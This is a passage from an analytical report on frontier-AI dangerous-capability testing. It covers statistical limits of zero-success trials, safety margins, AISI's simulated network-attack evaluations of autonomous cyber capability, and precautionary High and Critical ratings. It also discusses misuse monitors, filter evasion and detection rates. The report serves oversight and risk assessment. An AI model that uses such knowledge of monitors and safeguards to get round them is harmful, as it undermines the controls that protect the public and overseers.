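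The second exemption is understandable because there are few qualified evaluators, particularly for biological hazards. It could also reward a developer for offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept, such as three days of access or a ban on publishing. The Commission could prevent this by asking to see the terms as well as the public call. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report auditors' misconduct.

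## Deciding on release with an uncertain estimate

Even independent evaluators usually deliver an estimate with a wide interval, and the developer has to decide on the release before anyone can narrow it. The developer should therefore consider how bad each kind of mistake would be and whether it could reverse the decision later.

### One success and many failures

One confirmed success can show that a model has a capability. Failures only put an upper bound on how often the model might succeed, and only for the tasks and settings that the evaluators tried.

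The size of that limit follows from a short calculation. If a model's true success rate is *p*, it fails *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluators look for the highest *p* at which this would still happen 5% of the time:

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 26%, and sixty failures in sixty attempts with a rate of up to 5%. For larger numbers of attempts, if all *n* fail, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

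Even a 5% success rate per attempt may be too high, because someone with 20 tries has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this person has at most a 5% chance of any success, the evaluators would need about 1,170 failures in a row, or roughly 58 for each try the attacker gets. In one of the simulated network attacks described earlier, the median attempt cost $168, so 1,170 attempts would cost about $200,000. A large developer could afford that for its most serious hazards.

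The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If a missing tool makes the model fail every time, sixty failures provide little more evidence than one. Some common statistical methods also become unreliable when every attempt fails. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that its bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when a success rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. A bootstrap resamples the observed results, so if all ten attempts failed, every resample contains only failures and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

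### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10.

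The success rate seems to have doubled from 30% to 60%, but ten attempts with each version are too few to establish that. The 95% interval runs from 7% to 65% for the first version and from 26% to 88% for the second. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, evaluators would need about 42 attempts with each version.

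Three successes were enough to rule a capability in, however. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. It did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks, because the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alerts.

The first version never finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. The institute cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that had ruled out the capability because of the earlier failures would have had to withdraw that conclusion.

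Counting finished steps as well as finished attacks gives an earlier warning. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, but it finished 16 of its 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. A model that stops at the first step would also finish no attacks, but it would be much further from being dangerous.

### Comparing the upper end with the threshold

A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between a measured result and the dangerous level. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include one because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. The simplest way to apply a margin is to compare the threshold with the upper end of the interval instead of the central estimate.

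In METR's example framework, a model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it can solve challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours at least half the time. Suppose evaluators estimate a new model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at three hours, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 6 hours. The upper end is below eight hours, so the model seems to fall short of the threshold.

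But the interval covers only the errors included in its calculation. If the evaluators think that an attacker with a better harness could extend the horizon by half, the upper end becomes nine hours and they can no longer rule the capability out. If they instead combined the two uncertainties like unrelated random errors, which partly cancel, the upper end would be about 6.7 hours. That would be too low here, because weak elicitation always makes a model look less capable than it is.

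Sometimes evaluators know that their result is too low but can't correct it. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons in cybersecurity, so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that the resulting estimates understate what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A developer that compared the capped figure with an eight-hour threshold would need a large margin to account for the cap alone.

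Anthropic builds a margin into some of its tests by using two thresholds. On its long virology tasks, a score below 50% rules out the need for a certain level of safeguards, a score above 80% establishes it, and a score in between means more evidence is needed. Anthropic reports that the best of five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one task and 90% on the other. Opus 4.6 already had the safeguards in question, so the results didn't change the decision.

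A developer can also change its margin by moving the threshold. In another Anthropic trial, experts used the model to plan difficult virology work, and graders counted critical errors in the plans. Anthropic had planned to treat an average of fewer than 4.5 errors out of 18 as an important warning. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered this threshold to 1.8, which it considers closer to what would matter in a real laboratory. Plans made with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, which is above both thresholds. Plans made with its predecessor averaged 5.6, which is only 1.1 errors above the old threshold but 3.8 above the new one. The change may well be justified, but developers should report such results against both thresholds so that readers can see how much of the margin comes from the change.

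### How the costs should set the margin

A margin of one standard error may be generous for one hazard and reckless for another. Suppose a release committee thinks there is a probability *p* that a model is above the dangerous level. Let *U* be the cost of an underestimate, which leads the committee to release a dangerous model without safeguards, and *O* the cost of an overestimate, which leads it to restrict a harmless one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost if *p* × *U* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *O*, or:

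*p* > *O* / (*O* + *U*)

If underestimating the model's capabilities would do as much harm as overestimating them, the committee should restrict the model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If underestimating them would do 99 times as much harm, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify restricting it.

The committee can convert this into a margin. In the following example, the dangerous level is a score of 50% on fifty tasks, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and the committee had no strong opinion about the model before the test.

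| Cost of an underestimate compared with an overestimate | Restrict if the chance of danger is above | Highest score at which to release without restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% | 44% |
| 19 times | 5% | 38% |
| 99 times | 1% | 34% |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 28% |

If weak elicitation and other omitted errors raise the standard error to 12 points, the highest acceptable score in the "99 times" row falls from 34% to 22%. A developer with better measurements can therefore release more models at the same level of caution.

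A committee that compares the upper end of the usual 95% interval with the threshold is also treating an underestimate as 39 times as harmful as an overestimate, even if nobody intended that judgement. The ratio follows from the roughly 2.5% of the probability that lies above the upper end. It may be about right for ordinary fraud, but it seems far too low for a pandemic.

The losses from a wrong estimate are guesses, like most inputs to a risk model, and few developers even state the level of risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies they studied below 25% on defining that level. Even without exact figures, a committee can see that an overestimate does much more damage if it leads to cancelling a release than if it leads to adding a filter that affects few users. The committee should therefore add the filter at a much lower probability of danger than it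 would require for cancelling the release.

### Treating a model as High without proof

OpenAI followed roughly this reasoning when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, on 17 July 2025. Its High level for biology covers models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. Among other measures, OpenAI made the model refuse suspicious requests and had experts review requests that its systems flagged.

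OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, to be very capable in cybersecurity but below the High level, and expected later models to reach that level soon. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

A developer can treat a model as High by applying safeguards as a precaution, but claiming that the model has High capability requires a demonstrated success. This distinction is easy to lose. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Developers should state in the system card whether a High label is a precaution or a measured result, because someone who later studies how fast capabilities grew might otherwise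 mistake one for the other.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later it began a limited release, in which only a small group could use the model's full cyber capabilities.

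A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, so OpenAI had to act on its doubt in August, while its own staff were still working with Astra. At the High level, a developer can often keep investigating a finished model until just before release.

### When the tests can no longer rule anything out

Anthropic faced a similar doubt about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but reached a different formal conclusion. Its AI R&D-4 threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic built its tests to be easier than this job, so a model that failed them could not do the job. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a model can do it, because a good researcher also has to plan for weeks and choose between goals.

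Opus 4.6 passed most of them:

| Test | Limit | Result for Opus 4.6 | Does it still help rule the ability out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level machine-learning code | 100 times as fast | 190 times, or 427 with an experimental harness | No |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times as fast | 34 times | No |
| Carry out a set of small research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 | No |
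| Predict a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 | Weakly |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 66% | Yes |

The experimental harness more than doubled the best result from the standard set-up. This is especially awkward because tools and prompts, rather than the model, may have been holding the scores down. Anthropic estimates that even a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours.

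Because the automated tests were nearly saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, with better harnesses and tools, the model was more than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, 11 thought this unlikely, 3 thought it likely, and 2 thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic followed up with the five who had given positive answers, some of which seemed to conflict with their other answers. It found that each of the five had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card therefore reports that none of the 16 thought the model was likely to reach this level within three months.

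The survey is weak evidence for ruling anything out. The zero-success bound applies to people as well as to attempts, so even if the 16 were a random sample, up to 17% of such staff could still hold the opposite view. Anthropic also doesn't describe a similar follow-up with the 11 who had said no, some of whom might have become less sure. Checking only the answers on one side biases the result towards the other, as happens when an auditor examines only a model's failures.

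thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects to the question itself. Someone who thought there was a 10% or even a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have had to answer no, although either figure is far too high to rule the ability out. Asking each person for a probability would have been no harder and would have shown how much doubt there was. thezvi also quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considers the decision contrary to the spirit of Anthropic's original policy and thinks that policy would probably have required a temporary halt to development.

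Beyond the survey, Anthropic's reasons included staff reports that the model struggled to manage week-long tasks, revise its plans when it learned something new, and keep track of large programs. The company's records of real work also contained many research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are better evidence than the survey's yes-or-no answers because they come from the job itself. Anthropic still called its case for ruling the ability out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that near-future models could well cross the threshold.

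Anthropic also prepared for the possibility that it was wrong and Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Crossing it would have required a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from a model with harmful goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic published such a case anyway on 10 February, shortly after the release. This weakens Barnett's argument for a halt, since the policy in force required these two safeguards and not a pause. But outsiders could examine the written case only after the model was in use.

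On this evidence the release was defensible, and thezvi agrees with it despite the criticisms. But the formal conclusion that Opus 4.6 "does not cross" the threshold was too strong. Anthropic would have described the evidence and its own actions more accurately by saying, "We can't rule it out, so we have applied the safeguards."

### Objections to the precautionary rule

Under the precautionary rule, a developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability applies the safeguards it would use if the model had it. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT agent as an example for other developers.

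Critics can object that the rule restricts useful models because of dangers that may not exist. How serious this objection is depends on the safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors send high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to an older, less capable model, which OpenAI expects to affect a very small portion of traffic.

Most of the affected users may still be innocent. Suppose one request in a thousand is malicious, and a monitor flags 90% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. It flags only about 1.1% of all requests, but 92% of those are harmless, and many may come from people who defend computer systems professionally. Developers can reduce this harm by giving verified defenders fuller access, as OpenAI does. They should also publish how many harmless requests they block, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the precaution is justified.

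A developer gives up far more by halting development than by adding a filter. Chris Painter of METR, whom thezvi quotes, points out that a developer that stops on its own has reason to think a less cautious competitor will take its place. This is a strong argument for having governments or the whole industry decide on halts, but hardly an argument against filters. Painter also asks what happens if evaluators concede that they can't rule these risks out, and whether society should then wait until someone proves them real. For a pandemic or a large cyberattack, proof might come only when one happens.

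Another objection is that precaution removes the incentive to measure well, because a developer that will apply the same safeguards whatever the tests show has little reason to pay for an eight-week laboratory trial. OpenAI's biology ratings lend this objection some support, since a rating that began as a response to doubt became routine. OpenAI explained the rating for its GPT-5 reasoning model in almost the same way as the one for ChatGPT agent, and by February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models".

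Requiring safeguards only after someone proves a danger would create a worse incentive, though, because the developers that tested least would find the fewest dangers and face the fewest restrictions. Under the precautionary rule, a developer that tests poorly keeps its restrictions, and one that wants to remove them has to produce better evidence. This encourages better testing as long as the restrictions are burdensome and regulators or outside evaluators don't accept weak evidence for lifting them.

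Developers also need measurements to know how close their models are to the next level. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated one Critical less than seven months later. A company that stopped measuring after applying the High safeguards could have missed that change. Each precautionary rating should therefore include a review date and a description of the evidence that would raise or lower it.

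The rule also needs a probability threshold, because nobody can completely rule out a capability. Even 1,170 failures leave some chance of success. A developer that says "we cannot rule it out" should state what probability it has in mind and the highest probability it would accept. Otherwise, a cautious company and a careless one could use the same sentence for very different risks.

### When to reopen a decision

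A release decision applies to one version of a model, under the conditions the developer assumed. Epoch AI explains that people disagreed about how Mythos Preview compared with GPT-5.5 partly because some benchmark results came from an early version, while selected outside users received a much stronger one. Because even small changes can matter, a developer that replaces the version it assessed should repeat at least the tests on which the decision depended, even if the name stays the same.

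A better harness can overturn a release decision. Stelling and colleagues point out that developers may then need new safeguards even though the model's own capabilities haven't changed. If an outsider doubles a score with a new harness, as Anthropic did with its own experimental one, the developer should rerun its hazard tests with that harness. Falling prices have a similar effect because attackers can afford longer attempts. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

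METR's example framework also calls for a new full assessment if one of the assumptions behind the decision changes materially. A developer might have assumed, for example, that its filters stop most misuse, that the model has no access to certain tools, or that a grader was accurate. Discovering a reliable way past the filters or a serious fault in the grader removes part of the basis for the decision, even if no one has been harmed.

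One confirmed case of serious misuse can show that a model has a capability, just as one success in a test can. A lack of known cases is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent. If a developer's monitoring detects one successful misuse in ten, then finding none is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 28 successes. Before relying on a lack of detected misuse after release, a developer should estimate its detection rate by having testers attempt misuse and counting how many attempts the monitors catch.

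New evidence can also justify lifting restrictions. A developer could relax the corresponding safeguards if a large laboratory trial estimated that a current model's help to novices was below the level the developer had agreed to tolerate, even at the upper end of the uncertainty interval. The developer should still ask whether the result applies to trained attackers, who weren't in the trial.

Reopening a release decision only helps if the developer can still act on it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model within hours. If it has published the weights, other people have copies that it can't recall, and some will remove the safeguards. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs a wider margin from the start, one that allows for better harnesses and cheaper computing for as long as people might use the model.
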